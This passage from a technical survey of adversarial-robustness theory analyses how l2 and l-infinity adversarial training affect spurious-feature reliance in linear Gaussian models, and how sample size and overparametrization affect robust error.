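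Larger ℓ∞ shifts can remove the reliance on the background. The average background value across all waterbirds, including those with matching and conflicting backgrounds, is (2ζ − 1)μ₂. A shift of ε = (2ζ − 1)μ₂ reduces this average to zero, so the background no longer correlates with the label. For m₁ = m₂ = 4 and ζ = 0.75, this happens at ε = 1. The second classifier then does not use the background and has a balanced accuracy of 97.7%.

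An even larger shift makes the background's weight negative, so the classifier treats water as evidence for a landbird. If ζ is only 0.55, ε = 1 is five times the shift needed, so the weight on the background becomes −0.16 times the weight on the bird, and balanced accuracy falls from 97.7% to 97.1%. Wang and colleagues likewise note that under weak bias the improvement occurs with smaller ε.

### The simulations

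Wang and colleagues tested the theory on synthetic Gaussian data with one dimension per feature. They first ran the one-shot procedure, training each of the two linear classifiers for 10 epochs (passes through the data). They then trained for 100 epochs, perturbing the data against the current classifier at every step. Both experiments used L-BFGS, scikit-learn's default optimiser for logistic regression.

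The one-shot runs broadly matched the theoretical maps for both norms. Some ℓ2 runs showed isolated improvements that disappeared at neighbouring settings, so Wang and colleagues attributed them to noise. The derivation above supports that explanation, since a small ℓ2 shift cannot reduce reliance in this model. The runs with perturbation at every step showed the same patterns as the one-shot runs.

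The theory uses the classifier with the highest training accuracy, while the simulations minimise a loss, so the two differ in more than sample size. Because their results still agree, the patterns don't seem to depend on how the classifier is chosen. But where the predicted change is only a few thousandths of a percentage point, sampling noise can easily hide it or reverse its sign.

### What the model leaves out

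Besides the missing theory for perturbation at every step, Wang and colleagues acknowledge that separability is hard to measure in real data, especially during adversarial training. They leave tests on complex data for later work. Under severe bias, the predicted effect of an ℓ∞ shift depends on whether m₁ or m₂ is larger. Someone training an image classifier can count how often backgrounds match labels, but cannot easily tell which of these two values is larger.

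The paper measures the accuracy differences on clean test data. They show how the shift affects distribution robustness, but not how much better the second classifier resists an attack.

The derivation also depends on both classifiers being linear. The worst perturbation against a nonlinear classifier differs from picture to picture, so the shifted clusters would generally no longer be Gaussian.

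Like the clean-data equation for τ, the equation for c can have several solutions. On clean data with the means that Wang and colleagues used, several solutions exist only when μ₁ is below about 0.6, μ₂ is above about 2.9, and ζ is in a narrow range. A large shift can create additional solutions elsewhere.

For example, with m₁ = 1 and m₂ = 4, the clean equation has a single solution at every ζ. After an ℓ∞ shift of ε = 0.5, the equation for c has three solutions at ζ = 0.75. Two of them are local maxima of accuracy on the shifted data, at 71.5% and 71.1%. The first weights the background about a third as much as the bird and has a balanced accuracy of 78% on clean data. The second weights the background almost twice as much as the bird and has a balanced accuracy of only 54% on clean data.

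At ζ = 0.77, only the solution that relies mainly on the background remains. The best classifier therefore changes abruptly somewhere between these two values of ζ, and balanced accuracy drops by more than 20 points. A numerical solver that stops at the first solution it finds could return the wrong classifier near such a jump, so one has to compare the training accuracies of all the solutions.

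## Why the two analyses disagree

The two papers largely agree on ℓ2 attacks. Moayeri and colleagues find that these attacks increase reliance on the spurious feature, and in the model of Wang and colleagues a small ℓ2 shift also increases it when both features have unit noise. The papers disagree mostly about ℓ∞ attacks. In the regression model, these attacks either leave the spurious feature's weight at zero or raise it, while in the classification model they can also lower it. This difference comes mostly from the spurious feature's weight before any attack.

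### The weight before the attack

In the regression model, the best clean weight on the spurious feature is zero, so an attack cannot reduce the model's reliance on it. In the classification model, the bird feature is noisy and the best clean classifier already uses the background whenever ζ is above 0.5, so the weight on the background can increase or decrease.

To see how much depends on this, one can change the starting point in the regression model and keep everything else. The following calculation is an illustration, not a published result. Let the label y be Gaussian with variance 1, and let

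core feature = y + noise of variance v₁

spurious feature = by + noise of variance v₂

where b plays the part of the data bias. Everything is still Gaussian, so ℓ2 adversarial training still gives the weights of ridge regression with some penalty λ. The ratio of the spurious weight to the core weight is

b(v₁ + λ) / (v₂ + λ)

When v₁ = 0, as in the setting of Moayeri and colleagues, the core feature determines the label, and the ratio rises from zero as λ increases. For b = 0.5, v₂ = 0.75 and λ = 0.5, the ratio is 0.2, as in the earlier example with weights (0.625, 0.125). If v₁ is 1 instead, with the same b and v₂, the ratio falls from 0.67 at λ = 0 to 0.60 at λ = 0.5.

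The ratio falls whenever the core feature is noisier than the spurious one. A ridge penalty acts like adding noise of equal variance to both features, which shrinks the cleaner feature's weight proportionally more. So even an ℓ2 attack on a regression model can reduce spurious reliance, if the model has any. The choice between regression and classification therefore does not explain the two papers' disagreement here.

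A starting weight above zero seems closer to practice, since ordinary networks trained on Waterbirds already do much worse when the background conflicts with the bird. But the bird feature need not be noisy in the classification model's sense, because small training sets and early stopping can also put weight on a background that adds no information. The regression model excludes both causes by assuming unlimited data and an exact minimum.

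### ℓ∞ attacks and the mean product

The effect of the norm is easiest to see in a classifier that needs no equation for c. The mean-difference classifier weights each feature by its mean product, which is the average of the label times the feature. It's used here only as an illustration, and the results below are not published ones. For a bird feature with class mean μ₁ and a background with mean μ₂, both positive single numbers, the weights are

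bird: μ₁

background: (2ζ − 1)μ₂

The factor 2ζ − 1 appears because the background has the right sign in a share ζ of the pictures and the wrong sign in the rest.

Now perturb the training set once, as Wang and colleagues do. An ℓ∞ shift moves every feature by ε against the label, so it lowers both mean products by ε. The ratio of the background's weight to the bird's changes from

(2ζ − 1)μ₂ / μ₁

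to

((2ζ − 1)μ₂ − ε) / (μ₁ − ε)

For ε below μ₁, cross-multiplying shows that the ratio falls exactly when (2ζ − 1)μ₂ is smaller than μ₁. An ℓ2 shift leaves the ratio unchanged because it is proportional to the weights. The table shows three cases with unit noise and an ℓ∞ shift of ε = 0.1. Balanced accuracy is for clean test data.

| μ₁ (bird) | μ₂ | ζ | Ratio before | Ratio after | Balanced accuracy before | Balanced accuracy after |
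|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 70.8% | 71.4% |
| 1 | 1.5 | 0.95 | 1.35 | 1.39 | 61.8% | 61.4% |
| 1.5 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 87.2% | 87.7% |

The first two rows have identical features and differ only in the bias, but the shift helps in the first and harms in the second. The effect reverses at ζ = 0.83, where the background's mean product reaches 1. In the third row, the background's mean is smaller than the bird's, so the shift lowers the ratio at every ζ. Nearly all of the change in accuracy is on conflicting pictures, where accuracy goes from 46.0% to 47.3% in the first row, from 27.1% to 26.3% in the second, and from 78.0% to 79.0% in the third.

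The same inequality appears in the regression model, where an ℓ∞ attack makes the model use the spurious feature only if ρk > 1. Here ρ is the correlation between the two features and k is the spurious feature's standard deviation. The label in that example equals the core feature, which has variance 1, so the core feature's mean product with the label is 1 and the spurious feature's is ρk. In both models, an ℓ∞ attack increases reliance on the spurious feature when that feature has the larger mean product. When its mean product is smaller, its weight falls in the classification model and stays at zero in the regression model.

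This also bears on whether the feature's scale matters, as Moayeri and colleagues argue, or its separability, as Wang and colleagues argue. The maps of Wang and colleagues use unit noise throughout, so a feature with a larger mean is always more separable, and the maps can't be used to distinguish the two effects. Least squares with labels of ±1 can, because it divides each mean product by the feature's variance within a class. A shift doesn't change that variance, so the condition for the ratio to fall stays the same.

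Multiplying the background feature in the third row of the table by three triples both its mean and its noise, so its separability is still 1 and the clean least-squares classifier makes the same predictions as before. But the background's mean product rises from 0.9 to 2.7, above the bird's 1.5, and the same ℓ∞ shift now increases reliance on the background. Scale is therefore a better guide than separability to how an attack with a fixed budget per coordinate changes reliance on a feature.

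### One-shot perturbation and adversarial training

Wang and colleagues perturb the data once, while Moayeri and colleagues analyse the full min-max problem. For the mean-difference classifier, one can solve both versions. Its weights minimise the linear loss, which is simply minus the margin, when their Euclidean length has a fixed cap. Under an ℓ∞ attack the average adversarial loss is

−w·m + ε‖w‖₁

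where m holds the two mean products. With the same cap on the length, the minimum has weights proportional to m with each entry moved toward zero by ε, as long as ε is below both mean products. These are exactly the one-shot weights.

Beyond that point the two procedures give different weights. For example, when μ₁ = 1.5, μ₂ = 1 and ζ = 0.55, the mean products are 1.5 and 0.1. With ε = 0.5, adversarial training sets the background's weight to zero, while the one-shot procedure subtracts 0.5 from both weights and gets (1, −0.4). Balanced accuracy is 93.2% for the clean classifier, 93.3% after adversarial training and 90.4% after one-shot perturbation. Someone who relied on the one-shot result would wrongly conclude that adversarial training lowers balanced accuracy.

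The agreement at smaller budgets extends beyond the linear loss. As long as no weight changes sign, ‖w‖₁ is a sum of the weights with fixed signs, so the adversarial loss equals the ordinary loss on the shifted data. For any convex loss that decreases as the margin grows, including the logistic loss, the second classifier therefore also solves the min-max problem if its weights are all nonzero and have the same signs as the first classifier's. In the two-feature Gaussian model, the signs stay the same whenever ε is below both mean products, because the features are independent given the label.

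This explains why the step-by-step simulations of Wang and colleagues matched their one-shot results. Their maps use ε = 0.01 and means of at least 0.5, so for an ℓ∞ attack the background's weight could change sign only if ζ were below 0.51. For larger ζ, the two procedures have the same solution, so only incomplete training or sampling noise could make their results differ. For ℓ2 attacks, the solutions differ only by an amount of order ε². The simulations therefore confirm that the one-shot substitute works at small budgets, but they do not test it under conditions where it could fail.

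In *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*, Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2022) studied larger budgets. They alternate between perturbing the data against the current linear classifier and fully refitting the classifier, so each round is a one-shot perturbation. The loss is the hinge loss, which is zero once the margin reaches 1, plus a ridge penalty. They prove that if ε exceeds a feature's mean product, a nonzero weight on that feature becomes zero or changes sign in the next round. They also prove that the alternation never settles if the data has many such features and the penalty is large enough.

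The min-max problem itself has a solution that gives all these features zero weight. The theorem requires only that each feature's mean has opposite signs in the two classes and that the features are independent given the label, so the data need not be Gaussian. Wang and colleagues' data meet both conditions, so under the hinge loss with a ridge penalty, true ℓ∞ adversarial training ignores the background once ε reaches (2ζ − 1)μ₂. Under weak bias, a larger one-shot shift reduces accuracy because the shift is substituted for the min-max problem.

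Balcan and colleagues also treat the problem as a game and find its equilibrium, where neither the attacker nor the classifier can do better by changing strategy alone. At this equilibrium, the attacker moves each weak feature just far enough to make its mean zero. This takes less than the full budget and leaves the classifier nothing to learn from the feature in either direction.

In a synthetic test, one feature agreed with the label 70% of the time and about 2,000 others had means of half the perturbation budget. Alternating between perturbing the data and refitting the classifier gave 100% clean accuracy and 0% accuracy under attack. Solving the min-max problem directly gave 70% on both. On handwritten zeros and ones, with a budget of a quarter of the pixel range, accuracy under attack after ten rounds was about 20% with the alternating procedure and about 80% with the direct one.

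The handwritten-digit test also shows that the failure depends on the number of gradient steps taken after each perturbation. With one step, the two procedures were about equally robust. A second step lowered the alternating procedure's robust accuracy by about 10 points, and a third brought the total drop to almost 20. With five steps, the gap was large. For a linear classifier with the exact attack, the gradient on freshly perturbed data is the gradient of the min-max loss, so with one step the two procedures are the same algorithm. This explains the match at one step, which Balcan and colleagues call surprising. Adversarial training that renews the attack at every step thus avoids the problem, while one-shot perturbation, which never renews it, is at the other extreme.

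*Unique properties of adversarially trained linear classifiers on Gaussian data* (Hayes, 2020) tracks individual gradient steps for a linear loss with uncapped weights. On average, a step adds a multiple of m − ε to a positive weight and of m + ε to a negative one, where m is the feature's mean product. If ε is below both mean products, both weights grow and their ratio approaches the one-shot ratio. If ε exceeds only the background's mean product, the background weight fluctuates around zero while the bird weight keeps growing, so the ratio goes to zero, as the min-max solution requires.

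The weight hovers around zero but is positive more often than negative. In Hayes's example, with a mean of 1, ε = 1.5 and a learning rate of 0.5, a positive weight falls by 0.25 per step and a negative one rises by 1.25, so five out of six values are positive. A classifier with only this feature therefore usually ends with the right sign, even though the attack reverses the feature's mean. Hayes did not see this tolerance of very large budgets in nonlinear classifiers trained on small colour photographs, and warns against applying such linear results to them.

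The two problems are easy to confuse. Min, Chen and Karbasi (2020), in *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models*, use the linear loss with a cap W on the size of each weight. For a feature with mean product u in the training set, they give the min-max solution as

W · sign(u − ε sign(u))

When ε exceeds |u|, this formula reverses the weight's sign, giving the one-shot answer. The reversed weight has an adversarial loss of W(|u| + ε), while a weight of zero has a loss of zero, so the formula doesn't solve the problem as stated.

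In the published version of the paper, Min and colleagues add that adversarial perturbations usually do not exceed the signal level in practice. The distinction would rarely matter if that were true of every feature, but Tsipras and colleagues explain fragile classifiers with a model in which many weak features all have means below ε. For a spurious feature, the relevant level is (2ζ − 1)μ₂, which is close to zero when the bias is weak, even if the background is clear.

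In regression, the substitute can fail even at small budgets. Suppose the core feature is again noise-free, the spurious feature has the same variance and a correlation of 0.5 with it, and the label noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. The first model has weights (1, 0), so a one-shot attack moves only the core feature under either norm. With ε = 0.5, the attack shifts the core feature up or down by 0.5 depending on the sign of the label noise, which makes that feature a noisy measurement. A model refitted to these data has a weight ratio of 0.20.

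True adversarial training gives 0.05 under an ℓ2 attack and exactly zero under an ℓ∞ attack. The fixed perturbation never changes the spurious feature, however much the second model uses it, while a real ℓ∞ attacker would perturb both features, since perturbing one doesn't limit how far it can perturb the other. This calculation is also only an illustration, but it means that applying the one-shot procedure to both data models cannot settle the disagreement.

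### Loss, budget and measure

The choice of loss can still change the direction of the effect. In all three rows of the table above, the classifier with the highest training accuracy responds to a small ℓ∞ shift in the same direction as the mean-difference classifier. With μ₁ = μ₂ = 2 and ζ = 0.95, the mean-difference ratio falls from 0.90 to 0.89 at ε = 0.1, and the least-squares ratio also falls, but the classifier with the highest training accuracy relies more on the background after the shift, as in the previous section. The mean products count all examples equally, however close they are to the boundary.

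Logistic regression gives more weight to examples near the boundary or on the wrong side of it, but the other examples still affect the fit, so its result in this case is uncertain. Minimising its adversarial loss for these values with unlimited data would give the answer. This requires only one-dimensional integrals, because the margin within each group is a single Gaussian variable.

The budget affects how much either paper's result matters. In the regression example just described, an ℓ2 attack with ε = 0.01 gives the spurious feature a weight of about 0.0006. Changes in the classification model can also be tiny at that budget.

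At large budgets, the same tendencies lead adversarial training to remove one feature entirely. With μ₁ = 1 and μ₂ = 1.5, adversarial training under the linear loss removes the background at ζ = 0.75 once ε reaches 0.75, and balanced accuracy rises from 70.8% to 84.1%. At ζ = 0.95 the bird has the smaller mean product, so a budget of ε = 1 removes the bird instead, and balanced accuracy falls from 61.8% to 50%. Moayeri and colleagues' model also loses the core feature when the spurious feature has a large scale. A fair comparison of the papers would require solving the min-max problem in both models over the same range of budgets, expressed as fractions of the core feature's mean product.

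The papers also measure reliance on spurious features differently. Moayeri and colleagues use those features' share of the squared weights, and Wang and colleagues use balanced accuracy. With one feature of each kind and fixed test data, this difference can't explain the disagreement, since balanced accuracy falls whenever the spurious share rises. With several features the measures can diverge because, for example, two spurious features that always agree can have large weights of opposite sign, which gives them a large share although their effects mostly cancel. Computing both measures for the same trained weights would show how often this happens.

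An experiment on images could test the explanation based on the starting point. Moayeri and colleagues found smaller background gaps in some ℓ∞-trained networks than in ordinary ones, and suggest this is because the ℓ∞-trained networks were less accurate overall and so had less accuracy to lose. Under the classification model, another possible explanation is that the backgrounds had smaller mean products than the objects. One could train ordinary and ℓ∞ networks on versions of the same pictures with ζ between 0.6 and 0.99, and compare those with similar clean accuracy. If the classification model is right and the background has a large enough scale, ℓ∞ training should reduce background reliance at low ζ and increase it at high ζ. Under the regression model, ℓ∞ training cannot reduce that reliance at any ζ.

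## Finite samples and the number of parameters

The two analyses above assume unlimited data. With a finite training set, a classifier can also be fragile because it was trained on too few examples, or because it has enough parameters to fit the noise in them. Theorists have calculated the exact size of these effects in several models, though mostly for data without a spurious feature.

### How many examples robustness takes

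*Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) compares the number of examples needed for clean accuracy with the number needed under an ℓ∞ attack. The data are two equally common Gaussian classes with means θ and −θ. With d features, θ has length √d, so a typical feature has a mean of about ±1. The noise has a standard deviation σ of at most a constant times the fourth root of d. A single labelled example (x, y) is then enough to give a linear classifier, with weights w = yx, whose clean error is at most 1% with high probability.

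With 10,000 features whose means are ±1 and σ = 6, training on one example gives a clean accuracy of about 99.7%, but an attack with ε = 0.25 reduces it to about 28%. The weights are mostly noise, which averages out in w·θ but raises the average absolute weight from 1 to 4.9, and the attack's effect is proportional to that average. Averaging yx over five examples is enough for 99% accuracy under this attack. With 100 million features and σ = 60, one example still gives 99.7% clean accuracy, but reaching 99% under the same attack takes about 170 examples.

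For any budget up to ε = 0.25, averaging needs at most a constant times ε²√d examples to reach a robust error of 1%. Schmidt and colleagues also proved that no learning algorithm can do much better. With fewer than a constant times ε²√d/log d examples, the expected robust error is close to 50% or higher, and a classifier that always gives the same answer achieves 50%.

In the proof, θ is drawn from a standard Gaussian. After n examples, the learner's best guess for θ is z, the average of yx multiplied by n/(n + σ²). Given these examples, new inputs are Gaussian around z in one class and around −z in the other, with the same spread. If no entry of z is larger than ε in absolute value, the attacker can subtract z from every input in the first class and add it to every input in the second. Both classes then have the same distribution, so no classifier can tell them apart.

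The entries of z have a standard deviation of √(n/(n + σ²)), and the largest of the d entries is about √(2 log d) times this standard deviation. Since σ² is proportional to √d here, the condition holds for n up to the order of ε²√d/log d. The attacker needs the training examples but not the classifier, so the same perturbation works against every model trained on those examples.

This fragility disappears with more data, unlike the fragility in the model of Tsipras and colleagues. It also depends on the type of data. If every feature is +1 or −1, a classifier can round each attacked feature back to the nearer value. This undoes any attack with ε < 1, so one example is again enough. Linear classifiers can't round, so they still need many more examples. Images of handwritten digits have mostly black or white pixels, and a similar thresholding layer reduced the number of examples that networks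 needed for robust accuracy. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, thresholding made no significant difference.

An adversarially trained network fitted the CIFAR-10 training set even under attack, but its test accuracy was 47% under attack and 87% on clean images. On SVHN, which has more than 600,000 images of house numbers, clean accuracy levelled off with far fewer examples than robust accuracy did. Both results fit the theory but don't show that the number of examples needed grows with √d.

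### How a random problem becomes a few equations

The bounds of Schmidt and colleagues contain unspecified constants. Exact values are available in the proportional limit, where n and d grow at a fixed ratio. In this limit, the learned weights still depend on the particular random training set, but summary quantities, such as the distance between the learned and true weights, converge to fixed values.

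Ordinary least squares is the simplest example. Let the features be independent with variance 1, let the label noise have variance ν², and write e for the difference between the fitted and true weights. With X for the n × d matrix of inputs, training minimises

‖noise − Xe‖₂ = max over ‖u‖₂ ≤ 1 of (u·noise − u·Xe)

The difficult term is u·Xe, which contains all n × d random numbers. The Convex Gaussian Minimax Theorem, a sharpened form of an older inequality by Gordon, allows one to replace it with

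‖e‖₂ g·u + ‖u‖₂ h·e

where g and h are vectors of n and d independent standard Gaussian numbers. The new problem is not the same as the original one, but because the original is convex in e and concave in u, the optimal values of the two problems and the lengths of their solutions approach the same limits.

The best u now points along noise − ‖e‖₂g, which has a length of about √n √(ν² + α²), where α is the length of e. The best e points along h, which has a length of about √d. Only α is left, and it minimises

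√n √(ν² + α²) − √d α

Setting the derivative to zero gives α² = ν²d/(n − d), which is also the extra error on new data. This error grows without limit as n falls toward d, where the model has just enough parameters to fit every label.

*Covariate Shift in High-Dimensional Random Feature Regression* (Tripuraneni, Adlam and Pennington, 2021) gives the exact average for any finite number of features d and examples n, ν²d/(n − d − 1). With 100 features and 300 examples, the limit is 0.500ν² and the exact value is 0.503ν². With only 110 examples, the limit is 10ν² and the exact value is 11.1ν². The limit is therefore least accurate when n is only slightly larger than d, where the error changes fastest.

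The formula also covers a change in correlation at test time. Suppose the features come in pairs whose correlation is ρ in the training data and zero in the test data. The extra error is then 1/(1 − ρ²) times as large, or 5.3 times for ρ = 0.9. When two features nearly always move together, the training data contain little information about how to divide the weight between them. A spurious feature can therefore get weight by chance, which adds little error as long as the correlation holds.

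The replica method often leads to equations of the same kind. It averages over training sets by considering several copies of the model trained on the same data, then extrapolates the number of copies to zero, which isn't rigorous. A rigorous alternative is to design an iterative algorithm that converges to the trained weights and can be tracked exactly with a few numbers.

### Regression under attack

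Javanmard and colleagues apply the comparison theorem to adversarial training with ℓ2 attacks, again for independent features. They start from the adversarial loss given earlier, (|y − w·x| + ε‖w‖₂)² for each example, treat the errors y − w·x as separate variables, and add a multiplier that forces them to match the data. X then appears only in a term like u·Xe, as before, so they can use the theorem to replace that term.

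The remaining problem is a min-max over five numbers. Its solution gives the length of the learned weights and their distance from the true weights, which are enough to calculate the loss on clean and attacked inputs. In simulations with 1,000 features, gradient descent closely matched the predictions.

With fewer examples than features, adversarial training against a small or moderate attack lowers the clean error. With ten times as many examples as features, adversarial training has almost no effect on the clean error at small ε and raises it at larger ε. The attack's similarity to a ridge penalty explains both results. A penalty makes the weights fit less of the label noise, which helps when examples are scarce. When examples are plentiful, the weights already fit little noise, and shrinking them mainly adds error.

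Without an attack, the clean error peaks where the number of features equals the number of examples, then falls again as the number of features grows. This pattern is called double descent. Stronger attacks in training move the peak toward more features per example. In a linear model, however, adding features also changes the inputs, so these curves don't isolate the effect of having more parameters.

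### Classification under attack

For two Gaussian classes, Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi find a sharp threshold in the ratio n/d. Below it, some linear classifier almost certainly gets every training example right even under attack. Above it, almost certainly none does. For ℓ2 attacks and unit noise, the threshold is the largest value over s between 0 and 1 of

(1 − s²) / average of (max(0, ε − s‖μ‖₂ + g))²

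where g is a standard Gaussian number and s the cosine of the angle between the weights and the class mean μ. For ‖μ‖₂ = 1, the threshold is 3.7 examples per feature without an attack and 1.5 with ε = 0.5.

Below the threshold, gradient descent on the adversarial loss converges in direction to a max-margin classifier, with margins measured after the attack. An ℓ2 attack lowers each margin by ε‖w‖₂, which is ε relative to the length of the weights. Since this reduction is the same for every margin, the max-margin classifier is the same as without the attack.

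This argument also applies to a biased training set, because it doesn't require Gaussian data. If a linear classifier without a constant term can fit the whole set under an ℓ2 attack, adversarial training that runs to convergence relies on the background exactly as much as ordinary training does. In the earlier geometric-skew example, the max-margin weights were (1.33, 0.33), and their ratio stays 4:1 for every ℓ2 budget below 0.73. Neither the increase that Moayeri and colleagues describe nor the changes that Wang and colleagues calculate occur here, because both analyses assume data that no classifier can fit perfectly under attack.

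A shortage of examples still makes the classifier less accurate because the cosine s stays below 1. Clean accuracy is Φ(s‖μ‖₂), and accuracy under an ℓ2 attack is Φ(s‖μ‖₂ − ε). With ‖μ‖₂ = 2 and as many examples as features, the formulas of Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi give s = 0.74 for the max-margin classifier. This classifier correctly labels 93% of clean inputs and 68% of inputs attacked with ε = 1, compared with 98% and 84% for the best classifier.

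Averaging yx over the same examples gives s = 0.89 and accuracies of 96% and 78%. So in this example, more than half of the accuracy lost under attack is due to the choice of classifier rather than the number of examples.

Above the threshold, adversarial training changes the classifier. In the paper's examples, training against ℓ2 attacks improved clean accuracy at every sample size shown. Training against ℓ∞ attacks improved clean accuracy at small attack budgets and reduced it at larger ones. Below the threshold, ℓ∞ training only reduced clean accuracy. Simulations with 400 features, averaged over 100 trials, were almost indistinguishable from the theory. Clean accuracy always fell as the number of features per example rose, without a double descent.

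*A High Dimensional Statistical Model for Adversarial Training* (Tanner, Vilucchio and colleagues, 2024) lets features differ in variance, in their importance for the label, and in how easily an attacker can change them. The label depends on a weighted sum of the features plus noise, and training includes a ridge penalty. Eight equations describe the result, and simulations with 1,000 features agreed well with them.

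If all features are of one type, adversarial training changes clean and robust error by at most a constant times d/n, so it has little effect when data are plentiful. If some features are more robust than others, a defence that concentrates on the fragile ones raises clean error but reduces the number of correct answers that an attack can flip. Overall, this defence lowers robust error when the attack is weak enough.

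Tanner and colleagues also find that training with a large enough budget can completely neutralise attacks on features unrelated to the label. But a background in a biased training set correlates with the label, so removing its influence can lower training accuracy. Their model can't represent that correlation because its blocks of features are independent of each other.

### Attacks that keep the true label

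Robust error usually counts an answer as wrong if it differs from the original label, even when the attack has moved the input across the true boundary. In the model of Tanner and colleagues, robust error therefore never falls to zero under attack, however many training examples there are.

If the true boundary is flat and the features have equal variance, an attacker who must leave the true label unchanged can still move an input parallel to that boundary. This can lower the score by ε√(1 − s²) times the length of the learned weights, where s is now the cosine between the learned and true weights. The attack uses only the part of the learned weights that is perpendicular to the true weights, so it weakens as the two align. At s = 0.74 it lowers the score by 67% as much as an unrestricted ℓ2 attack can, and at s = 0.99 by 14% as much.

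In *On the existence of consistent adversarial attacks in high-dimensional linear classification*, Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro (2025) derive the exact error under label-preserving attacks. They find that models become more vulnerable to these attacks as the number of parameters per example grows, which fits the calculation above.

### Does extra width help?

Random-features models let researchers add parameters without changing the inputs. In *The curse of overparametrization in adversarial training*, Hassani and Javanmard (2022) study a model with k random ReLU units, shifted to have mean zero, and adversarially trained output weights a. The label is a linear function of d independent inputs plus noise, and the attacker can change the inputs by up to a fixed ℓ2 distance.

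The damage an attack does to a two-layer network generally depends on the input, but here that dependence disappears in the limit. An attack of fixed size ε switches very few units on or off, so the network is nearly linear around each input, and the damage is ε times the length of the network's gradient there. This length is nearly the same for almost all inputs, so Hassani and Javanmard can use a single penalty for the whole training set.

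They then replace each unit's output with a linear function of the input plus independent Gaussian noise, and prove that this leaves the limit unchanged. The comparison theorem then reduces the problem to five numbers again. The bound on the error from treating the network as linear shrinks as log d/d^(1/6), too slowly to guarantee much at realistic sizes. Even so, the theory matched simulations with 100 inputs and 300 examples very well.

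When ε is close to zero, the error in one example is lowest at infinite width, but under attack, extra width can increase the loss. With three examples per input, noise-free labels and ε up to 0.5, the best network has more units than examples, but the loss under attack rises beyond some width. With 100 or more examples per input and ε = 0.1, the loss in one setting rises with width over the whole range.

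With larger attacks (ε of at least 1) and three examples per input, adversarially trained networks of every width have a higher loss under attack than a model that always predicts zero. These attacks are strong, because ε = 1 can change the true function's output by one standard deviation.

Tripuraneni and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion about width for covariate shift, where the distribution of the inputs changes but the rule linking inputs to labels does not. They train a random-features model on clean inputs with covariance Σ and test it on inputs with covariance Σ*. Once the model has more units than training examples, adding units never increases the error on the shifted inputs or the gap between that error and the error on unshifted inputs.

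Without a ridge penalty, their formulas reduce to a simple form when k > n. The error on any test distribution is

A + K / (k/n − 1)

where A and K depend on the test distribution but not on the width. Two test distributions share the same k/n. If one plots the error on one against the error on the other for models of different widths, the points therefore lie on a straight line. With a ridge penalty the relation is only approximate, and it fails when there are fewer units than examples.

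Tripuraneni and colleagues suggest that this explains similar linear trends in image classification. They cite a 2019 study by Recht and colleagues, in which models that scored one point higher in accuracy on CIFAR-10 tended to score 1.7 points higher on a newly collected test set.

For example, take pairs of inputs with correlation 0.5 in training and none at test time. With ReLU units, two examples per input dimension and label noise of variance 0.1, their formulas give these errors:

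| Units per example | Correlation unchanged | Correlation absent | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.423 | 0.487 | 0.063 |
| 11 | 0.142 | 0.181 | 0.039 |
| Infinite | 0.111 | 0.147 | 0.036 |

Making the model wider removes a little under half of the gap, and the rest remains at any width. The simulations, with 512 inputs, agreed well with the theory.

Both papers' results favour very wide models when there is no attack, so they are consistent. The papers differ in their test conditions. A covariate shift is fixed in advance, so errors in different directions partly average out over the test set. An attacker chooses the worst direction for each input, so the damage depends on the length of the gradient even when the average error is small. Hassani and Javanmard also use adversarial training, which requires the model to fit a whole neighbourhood of each example. Calculating the loss under attack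 for the ordinarily trained models of Tripuraneni and colleagues would show how much of the difference comes from training.

The covariate-shift result also doesn't settle whether width reduces reliance on a spurious feature. Changing the bias ζ is a covariate shift if the bird alone determines the label. But Tripuraneni and colleagues draw the true weights at random, with equal variance in every direction, so every feature is relevant to the label. In the linear model of Sagawa and colleagues, where one feature is spurious, extra parameters can instead lower accuracy on the smallest groups.

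### Can a model fit noisy labels and stay robust?

Theorists call it benign overfitting when a very large model fits every training label, including wrong ones, and still does well on new data. Chen, Cao and Gu (2021) proved in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Linear Classification* that this can also happen under adversarial training. Their data have two classes with means ±μ and independent noise in d features, and a small fraction η of the labels may be wrong. If ‖μ‖₂ grows faster than the fourth root of d but no faster than √d, and the attack is moderate, both clean and robust error approach η.

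Memorising a wrong label does little harm here because the noise vectors are long and nearly perpendicular, as in the model of Sagawa and colleagues. In simulations with 50 examples and 10% wrong labels, the training error was zero. As d grew, both test errors fell steadily toward 10% when ‖μ‖₂ = d^0.3, but fell and then rose when ‖μ‖₂ = d^0.2.

The theorem applies when the number of features, d, is at least a constant times n² log n, where n is the number of examples. For 1,000 examples, that is about seven million features multiplied by the constant. Chen and colleagues note that the theorem is therefore not directly comparable with results in the proportional limit, where d grows in proportion to n.

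The permitted attacks also become very small as the attack norm approaches ℓ∞, with ε of order ‖μ‖₂/d. If one rescales the noise in the model of Schmidt and colleagues to 1, a single example is enough for any ε up to ‖μ‖₂/(4d^(3/4)). This limit is larger than ‖μ‖₂/d in high dimensions, so the two results are compatible.

*The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness* (Hao and Zhang, 2024) proves that, in regression, the shortest weight vector that fits all the labels is vulnerable to attack in the settings where overfitting is otherwise benign.

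Suppose, for example, that a few useful features have variance 1 and a million useless ones have variance 0.00001 each. With 1,000 examples and label noise of variance 1, the model fits the noise almost entirely through the useless features. The weights on these features add only about 0.001 to the clean error because the features vary so little. But the weights have an ℓ2 norm of about 10, so an ℓ2 attack with ε = 0.1 can change a prediction by 1, which is the standard deviation of the label noise.

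The useless features also act like a ridge penalty on the useful ones. The penalty λ equals the total variance of the useless features divided by n, which is 0.01 here. The weights that fit the noise have a squared length of about ν²/λ, so a larger λ would make the model more robust, but it would also shrink the useful weights and raise the clean error.

In the classification model, the equivalent penalty is about d/n, which is larger than n under the theorem's conditions. Such a penalty would shrink a regression model's predictions almost to zero. A classifier can tolerate this shrinkage because only the sign of its score matters, and its memorised labels then take very little weight. This tolerance is the main reason the two results differ.

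Sabelli's exact description of stochastic gradient descent under ℓ2 attacks can't show which case is more typical, because it uses a new example at every step and the model therefore can't memorise labels.

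## Whether the training algorithm makes a model fragile

Even when the data allow a robust classifier and examples are plentiful, training can settle on a fragile one. This provably happens in some two-layer networks trained on clean data. In linear models, the outcome depends on whether the training algorithm's norm matches the attack's.

### Linear models and the largest margin

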